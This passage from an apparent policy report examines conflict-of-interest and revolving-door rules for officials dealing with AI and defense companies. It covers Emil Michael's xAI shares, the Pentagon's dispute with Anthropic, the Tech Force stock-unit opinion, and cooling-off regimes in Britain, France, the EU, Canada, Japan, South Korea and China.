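Sacks could in principle have kept his startup stakes as a full-time official, because the same waiver test would have applied. But the White House cited his temporary status when it granted the waiver, and Warren and Stansbury say that agencies apply the test more leniently to special government employees. The rules differ most clearly on outside jobs. A full-time official could not have accepted pay from Craft for time spent advising the president, and as a full-time official Musk would have faced far stricter limits on representing Tesla and SpaceX before the government while running them.

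SGEs are also easier to hire because they skip the usual competition for federal jobs, although full-time political appointees often do too. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counted at least a dozen people besides Musk with potentially major conflicts of interest whom the administration had placed in high-level jobs as SGEs. The group may define major conflicts broadly, but the jobs it lists, including posts at the Treasury and Homeland Security, are very different from advisory committee seats.

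Musk's realistic alternative to becoming an SGE may have been an informal advisory role rather than a full-time post. He had first proposed to advise from outside government, as the investor Carl Icahn did in President Trump's first term. Section 208 would not have applied to Musk then, and he would not have had to file a disclosure form. He would also have had no official post from which to direct anyone, at least on paper. A strict rule for SGEs could push wealthy advisers into this informal role, unless it also covered outsiders who do an official's work.

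Warren and Stansbury's bill would apply most ordinary ethics rules to SGEs from their 61st day. The Office of Government Ethics would have to agree to waivers for SGEs, except for ordinary members of advisory committees, who make up most SGEs. The bill would also bar SGEs who own or lead billion-dollar companies from official contact with agencies that regulate those companies or buy from them. That would have ruled out much of Musk's work, including any official contact with the Pentagon. The bill would not cover people with company stock who serve under other kinds of appointment, which could include the Pentagon's technology chief, Army reserve officers recruited from technology companies and engineers in the government's Tech Force.

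## Officials and loaned engineers who keep company stock

Full-time officials can keep company shares too. Emil Michael has been the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering since May 2025, and he manages its dealings with AI companies. Early in his career he was a White House fellow and then a special assistant to the secretary of defense. He later became an executive at Uber and invested in dozens of startups.

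### Michael's ethics agreement

Nominees for posts like Michael's must commit in writing to steps that avoid conflicts of interest. Michael signed his ethics agreement on March 20, 2025 (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). He promised to sell some holdings within 90 days of confirmation, including shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla and stakes in more than a dozen investment funds, one of them run by Sacks's firm.

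He could keep many other holdings, including stock in the AI search company Perplexity and the AI chipmaker Cerebras, as long as he stayed out of particular matters affecting them. The Pentagon reasoned that recusing himself from matters involving Cerebras would not substantially limit his ability to do the job.

When Michael resigned his position at Perplexity, some of his shares had not yet vested. The company had the right to buy those shares back for no more than he had paid, or it could let him keep them, so it could decide how much of its stock a future Pentagon official would own.

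The agreement names neither xAI nor KQ Partners, the entity through which he held his xAI shares, so it set no date for selling them. He still could not work on xAI matters, because he also promised to stay out of matters affecting any company in which he knew he had a financial interest.

### The sale of the xAI shares

IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that Michael disclosed an xAI stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million in March 2025. That July, two months after he took office, the Pentagon chose xAI for one of its four frontier AI agreements. On December 18 the Office of Government Ethics issued him a certificate of divestiture, which lets officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell an asset to avoid a conflict of interest. On December 22 the Pentagon announced a second agreement, to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for three million military and civilian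 personnel. Michael sold the shares on January 9, 2026, for between $5 million and $25 million.

Disclosure forms give only ranges, so his gain was between $4 million and $24.5 million. The $24 million in some headlines is close to the maximum. No public record shows who bought the shares or how the price was set.

The Pentagon did not answer specific questions about the sale. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claim otherwise was false. Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told reporters that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official hold AI stock while involved in AI matters.

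Both could be right. Michael would have broken section 208 only if he took part personally and substantially in a matter affecting xAI, and no published evidence shows that he worked on either agreement. But to comply, he would have had to leave xAI to someone else for his first eight months in office, when dealing with AI companies was a large part of his job. The Pentagon has not said who handled xAI in that period.

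The agreements probably account for very little of Michael's gain. If xAI was worth $200 billion, even $200 million of pure profit would have raised its value by only 0.1 percent, or $5,000 to $25,000 on a stake the size of his. Investors' enthusiasm for AI companies better explains why the shares rose at least fivefold. The legal question, however, depends on whether he took part in a decision that affected his stake, not on how much he made from it.

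### The dispute with Anthropic

Michael also became the public face of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

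The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

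OpenAI was the first to benefit. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that the administration was replacing Anthropic with OpenAI. The amendment that placed OpenAI's engineers with military units is dated February 27, the same day as Trump's order.

Michael defended the designation on CNBC on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that he objected to Anthropic's terms because they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that the department's suppliers make weapons, so a product they cannot use for that work puts the department's supply chain at risk. Steve Bannon, usually an ally of the administration, complained about the timing because the shares were already falling back toward their offer price.

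Michael's xAI shares are a poor explanation for the designation. He had sold them almost two months before Hegseth made the decision, and the first company to benefit was OpenAI. However, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began months before the decision, so he owned part of a competitor during some of it. An official with no shares could also object to a supplier deciding how its customer may use a product. If Michael was biased, the outlook of his former industry, where Anthropic's restrictions were unusual, would explain it about as well as money.

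### The court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record justifying the government's actions "slim". She found the designation invalid under the first law, section 3252 of the military code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" could compromise a national security system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Her permanent injunction remains in force.

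The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations. The majority also saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, which Judge Lin had found to be the reason for it. The Pentagon had skipped a required procedure, but the majority considered that harmless.

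According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

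The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

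The two courts disagreed about the government's motives, but lawyers' summaries of the rulings do not mention any official's investments. The rulings address whether the Pentagon treated a company lawfully and provide little evidence about whether the revolving door affected the decision.

### The U.S. Tech Force

Michael at least had to give up his positions at the companies in which he kept stock, but managers in the U.S. Tech Force do not have to. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, started the program in 2025, after the administration had pushed out more than 20,000 government technologists, mainly to recruit early-career engineers. It is also recruiting over 100 managers from more than 20 companies, including Anduril, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.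 These managers can take unpaid leave from their companies, work for the government for a year or two, and then go back.

Technology companies pay much of their staff's compensation in restricted stock units, which employees usually lose if they leave before the units vest. Section 209 of the criminal code forbids federal employees to take outside pay for their government work, and both the employee and the company can face prison or a fine. The Office of Personnel Management asked the Justice Department whether staff could keep vesting their units while on loan to the government.

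The department generally answered yes in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), dated March 3. It considers a hypothetical Company A that gave an employee units in December 2024, before anyone had discussed Tech Force. The units vest in equal quarterly installments over three years, on the sole condition that the employee still works at the company. In January 2026 the employee starts a 12-month job at an agency that buys from Company A.

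OPM accepted that the employee is a federal employee, that the units supplement a salary and that they come from outside the government. The remaining question was whether they are pay *for* government work. The lawyers look for an "intentional, direct link" between the two, using six factors:

| Factor | The opinion's answer | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between the agency and the company | Probably no problem | The contract is a small part of each side's budget or revenue |
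| The employee's power to help the company | Very limited | GS-14 rank, separate technical projects, no policy role, recusal from company matters |
| The company's stated intent | No problem | The company confirms that it is not paying for government service |
| Other signs of its motive | It wants to reward past work and keep staff | The award was routine and came well before the nomination |
| Whether people outside government get the same benefit | Probably yes | The company also grants leave for other reasons, ideally for other jobs |
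| Whether the payment depends on government service | No | The amount and schedule were fixed in 2024, and everyone on leave has equal terms |

The opinion compares the units to a mortgage benefit that Stanford University let a professor keep while on leave for a government job. It calls the units a closer question than a rule that counts time in government toward future vacation. It also acknowledges that the office had apparently never before considered a company that directly helps its own employee into a paid government job.

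The lawyers warned that granting new units during government service could create the forbidden link. A special award shortly before or after the company nominates someone could do the same, so they advised OPM to have companies make nominations only after any such award. A company could also get into trouble by giving better benefits to people on government leave than to people on leave for other jobs. In the example, staff on civic leave keep their health insurance for up to 13 months, and the lawyers did not know whether staff on other kinds of leave would.

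The opinion's reasoning is sensible for a junior engineer from a large listed company but harder to apply to the people most likely to use it. The lawyers understood that Tech Force would mainly recruit young, relatively inexperienced people on standard pay packages, but an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably be used mostly for the managers. GS-14 is also only one grade below the top of the ordinary federal scale.

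The opinion's hypothetical company is large, publicly traded and diversified. OpenAI, xAI and Anduril were all private when the opinion came out, and the lawyers expressly excluded startups, whose policies are less settled and which may use stock mainly to save on salaries. OpenAI is not a typical startup, and its awards may well be as standardized as Microsoft's, but the opinion does not address how such a company should be treated. Palantir and Anduril also differ from the hypothetical company because they depend heavily on government customers. Under the opinion, a contract could be a problem if it supplies a large part of the company's revenue.

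### Conflicts the opinion leaves to section 208

The lawyers were told to assume that Tech Force staff would withdraw from any matter affecting their company. This assumption also supports their answer on section 209, because an employee who cannot work on such matters has little power to reward her company for her stock. If staff do not withdraw in practice, part of the argument for letting them keep their stock units no longer holds.

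Someone on leave from a company is still its employee, so Section 208 treats all the company's financial interests as hers, and selling her shares would not remove the conflict. An OpenAI manager on leave could not help an agency choose between OpenAI and Google, write a requirement for a purchase on which OpenAI was expected to bid, or assess how well an OpenAI product was working. If her project is to introduce AI across the agency, she may be allowed to do little of the work. Painter told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while owning AI stock "would have been a no-go" in the Bush White House.

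The opinion suggests that, as a simple precaution, a company not lend staff to an agency with which it has an unusually strong relationship, but says the law does not require this.

Even perfect recusal would not solve the whole problem. A plan to use more AI throughout the government might be too broad to count as a particular matter, so the manager could work on it even though her company would benefit. She could also return to OpenAI knowing which projects the agency planned next. Section 208 also doesn't address a manager's sincere belief that her company's way of building AI is the best one, which she is likely to hold after years of working there.

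Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing a workforce it already had with people who might be beholden to an outside employer. OPM answers that the opinion helps it recruit talented people for short periods of public service, and the agency plans more programs of this kind. The case for the program is strongest where the government has no other way to get the skill, a shortage its own dismissals partly caused.

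### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI who was advising another AI company. They were to advise the Army on technology part-time, for about 120 hours a year according to press reports at the time.

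The three serving executives did not have to leave their companies, take leave or sell shares. Federal law generally counts reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty only for training, and section 209 does not apply to special government employees. The question that took the Justice Department 21 pages for Tech Force therefore hardly arises for them. (It also means that the bill from Warren and Stansbury might cover them after all, depending on the kind of duty they perform.)

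Section 208 still applies to the officers while they are on duty. Press reports said they would not work on projects involving their own companies. That is easier to arrange for officers who advise for 15 days a year than for those in full-time jobs, but advice about what kinds of technology the Army needs is hard to separate from what Palantir or OpenAI sells.

### What each person gains if the company prospers

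The table shows how much each person would gain from a 1 percent rise in the company's value. Michael's figures come from the price range of his xAI sale. The other two sets of figures are invented because neither group's holdings are fully public.

| | Michael, just before he sold | Tech Force manager | Detachment 201 executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $5 million to $25 million in xAI | $400,000 in unvested units | $50 million in shares |
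| Gain from a 1 percent rise | $50,000 to $250,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 |
| Job at the company | None | On leave, with a job to return to | Still in it |
| Time in government | Full-time | Full-time, one or two years | About 15 days a year |
| Say over purchases | High | Low, on paper | Advice only |

The manager's $400,000 is the amount that would remain unvested from a $600,000 award after the first four of 12 installments on Company A's schedule. Half of that would vest during her year in government, and the other half only if she returned to the company.

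A single contract would rarely change the value of these stakes much. Pure profit of $200 million would be 0.02 percent of a $1 trillion company's value, or $80 to the manager and $10,000 to the executive. The manager could lose far more by annoying her employer than she could gain from its share price, since her last $200,000, her job and her next award all depend on her returning. The executive is in a similar position, because his pay and standing depend on how well he serves the company the other 350 days of the year.

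A decision about the whole market could be worth much more to the executive. If the government moved most of its work onto frontier models, the labs' value might well rise by several percent, and the executive would gain millions of dollars. Section 208 would also be hardest to apply to such a decision, since it would not be about any one company.

Michael no longer owns the xAI shares, but he has more influence over such decisions than the others do. In October 2026 he was a member of President Trump's "super intelligence" task force and threatened to use export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Under his ethics agreement, he would have to check whether such measures directly affected any AI company whose stock he had kept.

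## Cooling-off rules outside the United States

Most American officials may take any job after leaving government, as long as they avoid certain contacts and wait out the pay ban if it covers them. Several other governments require officials to ask before joining a company they dealt with, and some can block the move. The table gives the main rules for senior people.

| System | Who decides | How long | Can a job be refused? | What backs the decision |
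|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, ministers | The prime minister's independent adviser gives advice | 2 years | He can call it "unsuitable", exceptionally | Publicity; possible loss of severance pay |
| United Kingdom, top officials | The prime minister, on a commission's advice | 2 years | In effect, through a two-year wait | Publicity |
| France | An independent transparency authority | 3 years | Yes | Void contracts, pension cuts; prison for some moves |
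| European Union staff | The institution they are leaving | 2 years | Yes | Disciplinary action |
| Canada | Nobody in advance | 5 years for lobbying | No, but the law bars some jobs for 1 or 2 years | Fines |
| Japan | Nobody since 2008 | 2 years for certain contacts | No | Discipline and fines |
| South Korea | A government ethics committee | 3 years | Yes | Fines or prison |

### The British rules

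Under the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, a former minister must seek advice on any job she wants to take within two years of leaving office. The adviser considers whether the job could look like a reward for past favors, whether she knows trade secrets or unannounced policy that would give the employer an unfair advantage, and whether there is any other reason for public concern.

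She may not lobby the government for two years, and former Cabinet members normally wait at least three months before starting work. The adviser can extend the wait to two years or keep her out of part of the employer's business. The lobbying ban is broader than most American contact bans because it covers the whole government, and general policy as well as particular contracts. But the adviser can shorten the ban or allow contacts that are a normal part of the employer's business, which could be a large exception for a company that sells to the state.

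The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* vary by grade. Officials in the two highest grades need approval for any outside job they take within two years of leaving. The Civil Service Commission, an independent body, advises on their applications and the prime minister decides. Lower-ranking officials need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they dealt with the employer in their last two years in office, and their own department decides. The rules normally last one year for those below the senior civil service.

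Departments can pay officials during a required waiting period, which could make the rules less of a deterrent to joining the government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that deterrent effect for stricter American limits.

The armed forces and intelligence agencies have their own equivalent rules. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains that the Ministry of Defence oversees the jobs that military personnel take after leaving, so the department that buys weapons also judges moves to the companies that make them.

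### The end of the advisory committee

Until October 13, 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised ministers and the most senior officials. Its advice had no basis in law. If someone ignored it, the committee could only set out the facts for the Cabinet Office to act on. Lord Pickles, its former chair, called the committee "toothless". The government abolished ACOBA and divided its work between the Civil Service Commission and Sir Laurie Magnus, the independent adviser on ministerial standards. Politicians had sat on ACOBA, but they have no role in the Commission's advice to officials (Markson, 2025, *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*).

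The rules did not change much. The main new sanction is that the government expects ministers who seriously breach their code to give up their severance pay of three months' ministerial salary, about £17,000 for a Cabinet minister in the House of Commons. But a minister who breaks a rule about her next job will usually have received the money already, and the Institute for Government points out that nobody can force her to repay it without new legislation.

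### Approvals at the Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence reviewed 106 applications over three financial years and approved all of them, some with conditions, according to Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026). It recorded no breaches.

Approving every application isn't necessarily a failure, since conditions may deal with most of the risks and people may not apply for jobs they expect the ministry to reject. It is harder to believe that the lack of recorded breaches means nobody broke the rules. The Times reported in 2025 that a former Army brigadier, within weeks of leaving the Army and during his cooling-off period, attended meetings with the Israeli arms company Elbit about a major contract it hoped to win.

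The magazine also reviewed almost a decade of published filings and found more than 120 applications to join companies in the defense sector. BAE Systems had hired 18 of the applicants and Babcock 13. Helsing, a much younger German company that makes military drones, had taken on two former ministers, a former chief of the defence staff and a former special adviser to the ministry. The adviser left the ministry in August 2023, joined Helsing in November and returned with the company the following February for a "routine industry engagement" meeting. Prospect found no evidence that he broke any rule.

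Pickles told the magazine that the ministry manages these risks better than other departments but is too close to its contractors. He also described a "cohort effect", in which officials look after their predecessors because they expect their successors to do the same for them. If he is right, an official deciding on a colleague's application has a personal stake in the decision, which an American prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case would rarely have.

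### Sunak at Microsoft and Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, took paid advisory jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, which were among ACOBA's last cases. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic found that Sunak had made no decisions specific to the company and had met with it only in groups, including a roundtable in May 2023 that its chief executive attended. The government signed its agreements with Anthropic after he left office. The committee concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward.

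ACOBA was more concerned about Sunak's influence on the AI sector. He had led the push for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched Britain's AI Safety Institute. American law largely does not cover such general policy work, but ACOBA treated it as a reason to restrict what he did for Anthropic.

The committee thought that what he knew had lost some of its value in the 14 months since he left, after a change of government and rapid change in AI. It still could not rule out that some of it was useful, so it set these conditions:

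- He may not use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he may not lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts to its advantage.
- In that period, he may not advise the company on bids or contracts with the government.
- His advice must be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics that do not conflict with his time as prime minister.
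- He may not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

The restrictions on advice go further than most American law, since Sunak could not help with a British bid even behind the scenes. Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing and said other senior staff would handle its dealings with the government.

ACOBA could do little to check any of this. It relied on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic told it, and nobody outside the company could observe what he said in its meetings. The conditions concern only the British government, so they would not have stopped him from approaching another country's government on Anthropic's behalf, although he had described the job as internal. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife founded, which reduces his financial motive but not the company's.

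All the conditions except the one on privileged information expired in July 2026, when Sunak had been in the job for barely nine months. As a member of Parliament, he still may not lobby for pay.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft dealt separately with Rishi Sunak's other job. Microsoft was arguably the more sensitive of the two employers, because it had announced a £2.5 billion investment in British data centers and AI in November 2023, while he was prime minister.

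### Osborne at OpenAI

The British cooling-off rules no longer covered George Osborne when he joined OpenAI in December 2025. He had stopped being chancellor, the finance minister, in July 2016, so the two years covered by the rules ended in July 2018. He therefore did not have to seek advice before taking the job, and no adviser could set conditions on it.

George Osborne, the former British chancellor, leads OpenAI for Countries, which offers AI technology and infrastructure to governments. According to City AM's *George Osborne*, he said he got the job by approaching the company himself. In the nine years since he left office, his inside knowledge will have become outdated and many of his former colleagues will have moved on, so there is a reasonable case for letting the restrictions end. But a former chancellor can probably still get a meeting with a finance minister, in Britain or elsewhere.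 David Cameron was in the same position when he lobbied for Greensill without breaking any rules.

The British rules cover more kinds of contact than the American ones but end sooner. After two years, a former defense minister may lobby for a contract she negotiated, which a former American official may never do.

### Other British moves into AI

Between July 2024 and September 2026, 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers took jobs at companies in the AI sector, according to a count by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres* relays the figure from The Guardian. Nine of the 38 had worked at the department that led on AI strategy. The count doesn't show how many people applied for such jobs and gave up.

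Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, appears to have taken a job much closer to lobbying than Sunak's own. He joined Anthropic's external affairs team, and ACOBA published its *Advice Letter* (2025) on the appointment in June of that year, less than a year after the government left office.

The Civil Service Commission seems to be continuing ACOBA's approach. When Michael Potter, a former official, applied to join the advisory board of the AI trade body UKAI, the Commission barred him from using privileged information and from lobbying until two years after he left office (*Advising board member UKAI trade organsiation limited*).

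The hardest recent case apparently fell outside this system. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money, when he accepted a senior job at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. He planned to remain chair. Officials learned of the plan on July 31 and agreed on safeguards in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit the company, according to a letter to Parliament by the science minister, McDonald (2026). They applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and the letter does not mention the Business Appointment Rules.

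Anthropic's hiring of Clifford became public on September 2. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald listed safeguards in reply but did not answer her question.

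Clifford decided to resign on September 6 and agreed to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) objected that he would still see confidential information about British startups that Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Officials had approved his plan, but he abandoned it within days of public criticism, which suggests that publicity restrained him more than the approval process did.

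### France

France combines prior approval with a criminal offense. For three years after leaving office, a former minister must ask the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life before taking a private-sector job. The authority also vets the most senior civil servants. Other officials apply to their own administration, which can refer doubtful cases to the authority. The authority's refusal is binding. It voids a former minister's contract for the job, and a retired civil servant who ignores it can lose up to a fifth of her pension for three years. Military officers go through a separate ethics commission.

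In 2022 the authority refused to let Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, a former transport minister, join the shipping group CMA CGM, and it stopped Cédric O, a former digital minister, from joining the board of the IT company Atos.

O later advised Mistral, the leading French AI lab, from its founding in 2023, held shares in it, and publicly opposed strict European rules for general-purpose AI models. Mistral did not exist while he was in office, so he could not have favored it in the hope of a job, but the policies he had worked on could still affect it. Any rule that depends on an official's past dealings with an employer will miss similar cases in an industry full of new companies.

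Article 432-13 of the French penal code makes it a crime for an official to work for, advise or invest in a company within three years of supervising it, contracting with it or advising on its contracts. Shares in listed companies are exempt. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000, or twice the proceeds if that is more. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official favored the company. The ban on advising also covers behind-the-scenes work.

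The offence can still be difficult to prove. François Pérol was deputy secretary-general at the French presidency while two banking groups negotiated a merger, and in 2009 he became head of the merged bank, BPCE. Prosecutors charged him under this article, but a court acquitted him in 2015 and an appeal court did so again in 2017. The dispute was over whether his work at the presidency was the kind of involvement the law covers, a question that could arise for any adviser who influences a decision without signing it.

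### The European Union

European Union staff must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the last three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or set conditions. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their former colleagues about matters they were responsible for.

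The European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop and buy weapons together, has similar rules. Its chief executive, Jorge Domecq, left in January 2020. That September he joined Airbus, one of Europe's largest defense contractors, as head of public affairs in Spain and a strategic adviser to its defense business. The agency approved both roles with conditions.

The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, concluded that the agency should have forbidden the move. She found the conditions too weak for the risks and difficult to monitor, and noted that Domecq had started work before the agency authorized it. She recommended that the agency forbid such moves in future where there is a clear conflict of interest. Her findings are not binding, and Domecq kept the job. The agency was ruling on its own former head, and his former colleagues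 may have found it awkward to refuse him.

### Canada

Since 2008, Canada has barred former ministers, their staff, top civil servants and the most senior military officers from lobbying the federal government for five years after they leave office, more than twice as long as in Britain. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is C$50,000. Canada does not vet jobs in advance.

Company employees break the ban only if lobbying would be a significant part of their work. A former deputy defense minister could not lobby for an AI lab as an outside consultant, but she could take a broad strategy job there and occasionally call an old colleague on its behalf. Under a separate law, ministers must wait two years, and other senior appointees one year, before joining a company with which they had significant official dealings in their last year in office.

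### Japan and South Korea

Japanese ministries long placed their retiring officials in companies and associations they supervised, a custom known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Officials throughout a ministry came to expect these jobs without having to negotiate for them. In 1998 prosecutors arrested defense procurement officials who had reduced the refunds that suppliers, including an affiliate of the electronics company NEC, owed for overcharging. Suppliers had given jobs to Defense Agency retirees, and the agency's head resigned over the affair.

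Japan used to require approval before officials joined companies closely connected with their work. A reform that took effect in 2008 replaced this requirement with bans on specific conduct. Ministries may no longer arrange jobs for their staff, serving officials may not seek work at companies they deal with, and former officials may not lobby old colleagues on certain matters for two years. In 2017 a monitoring commission found that the education ministry had secretly continued to arrange jobs, and the ministry's top civil servant resigned. The ministry had ignored the ban for years, but the commission's discovery shows that such bans can work if someone looks for breaches.

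South Korea kept its prior-approval rule and tightened it. After the ferry Sewol sank in 2014, killing more than 300 people, the public learned that retired maritime officials had worked for the bodies responsible for checking ships. Parliament then extended the restricted period from two years to three. During that period, senior officials need clearance from an ethics committee to join a company related to their work in their last five years in office, and working without it is a crime. The committee approves most applications.

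### Prior approval or a list of bans

Prior approval covers more of a former official's work for a company. If Britain's rules had applied to Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, he would have needed advice before joining OpenAI, and the two-year lobbying ban would have conflicted with his duty to meet government officials. An adviser could also have kept him from working on any of OpenAI's bids.

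Approval requirements have not been better at changing behavior where the approving body is weak or close to the applicant. The British defense ministry refused nobody in three years, and the European Defence Agency approved an application from its own former head. The French authority, which is independent of the departments and can void a contract, has turned down former ministers. These are only a few cases, and France may have received more objectionable applications, but the difference is in the expected direction.

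Breaches are hard to detect under both methods. A former American official has reason to be careful because she risks prison, while a former British minister risks embarrassment and perhaps £17,000. Neither method does much about an official who favored a company in the hope of a job that never came, because she made no move that needed approval and no contact that could be prosecuted.

No study appears to have compared contracts under the two methods. Based on the cases alone, prior approval by an independent body is probably better than the American method for senior people, provided that breaking its conditions carries a real penalty. For the far larger number of mid-ranking officials, individual vetting would cost more and probably become a formality, and a short list of clear bans may work as well.

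## Personnel movement between the Chinese state, military and technology firms

China bars senior officials from jobs related to their old work for three years after they leave office, the same waiting period as in France. The ban probably does not apply to the most important personnel moves in Chinese defense, because the Communist Party appoints both the officials who oversee weapons production and the heads of the state companies that make the weapons. An executive who moves from a missile maker to a ministry arguably still has the same employer.

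### One employer on both sides

Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the Chinese defense industry, according to *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026). Their top executives hold the rank of vice minister, and the Party moves them between companies as it moves governors between provinces. When Zhou Xinmin, the head of the country's main aircraft maker, disappeared from public view, the chairman of China North Industries Group, the army's largest supplier, replaced him.

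An official's next job in China's state sector depends mostly on pleasing the Party, whereas the American idea of a revolving door assumes it may depend on pleasing a company. The government has also capped state executives' pay since 2015, so moving from a ministry to a state company doesn't bring the kind of raise Druyun expected from Boeing. An official might still be lenient with a state company if its chairman outranks him or could become his boss.

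The term fits better where a company is privately owned, or where a retired official sells his connections for his own profit.

### How people move

Some defense executives rise to high political office. In 2013 Ma Xingrui went from running China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which builds the country's space rockets, to heading the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which regulates the defense industry. By the end of that year he had a senior Party post in Guangdong province, and in 2022 he joined the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. Zhang Guoqing, who had run China North Industries Group, joined the Politburo at the same time and became a vice premier in 2023. Both had spent many years in companies that sell to the state, so they may have brought a shared outlook to office.

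Officials also go on secondment (*guazhi*) to companies, universities or other parts of government. They keep their personnel ties to the agency that sent them and normally return to it. The American Tech Force is similar, except that the permanent employer is the company.

In 2019 the city of Hangzhou said it would send "government affairs representatives" to 100 local companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely, according to CNN's *China is sending government officials into companies like Alibaba and Geely* (2019). Their stated job was to improve communication and help with important projects. South China Morning Post's *China assigns officials to 100 companies in nation's cradle of private enterprises* reported that the list also included the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and that the officials would have no control over the companies. Alibaba told Reuters reporter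 Horwitz that the plan would not interfere with its operations. Even without formal power, the officials could have learned a lot about the companies and passed on the city's wishes. They could also have advocated for the companies at city hall, which was close to what the city promised.

A board seat gives an official more power than a liaison post. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trains some of China's most widely used AI models. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The investor chose Wu Shugang, an official from the internet regulator.

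Party committees are much more common. Chinese companies must let Party members organize at work, and in state companies the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. According to BusinessDay, Alibaba had Party cells by 2019 and its top executives spent much of their time dealing with officials. A cell in a private company may do little beyond study sessions and volunteer work, so its existence alone is weak evidence of Party control.

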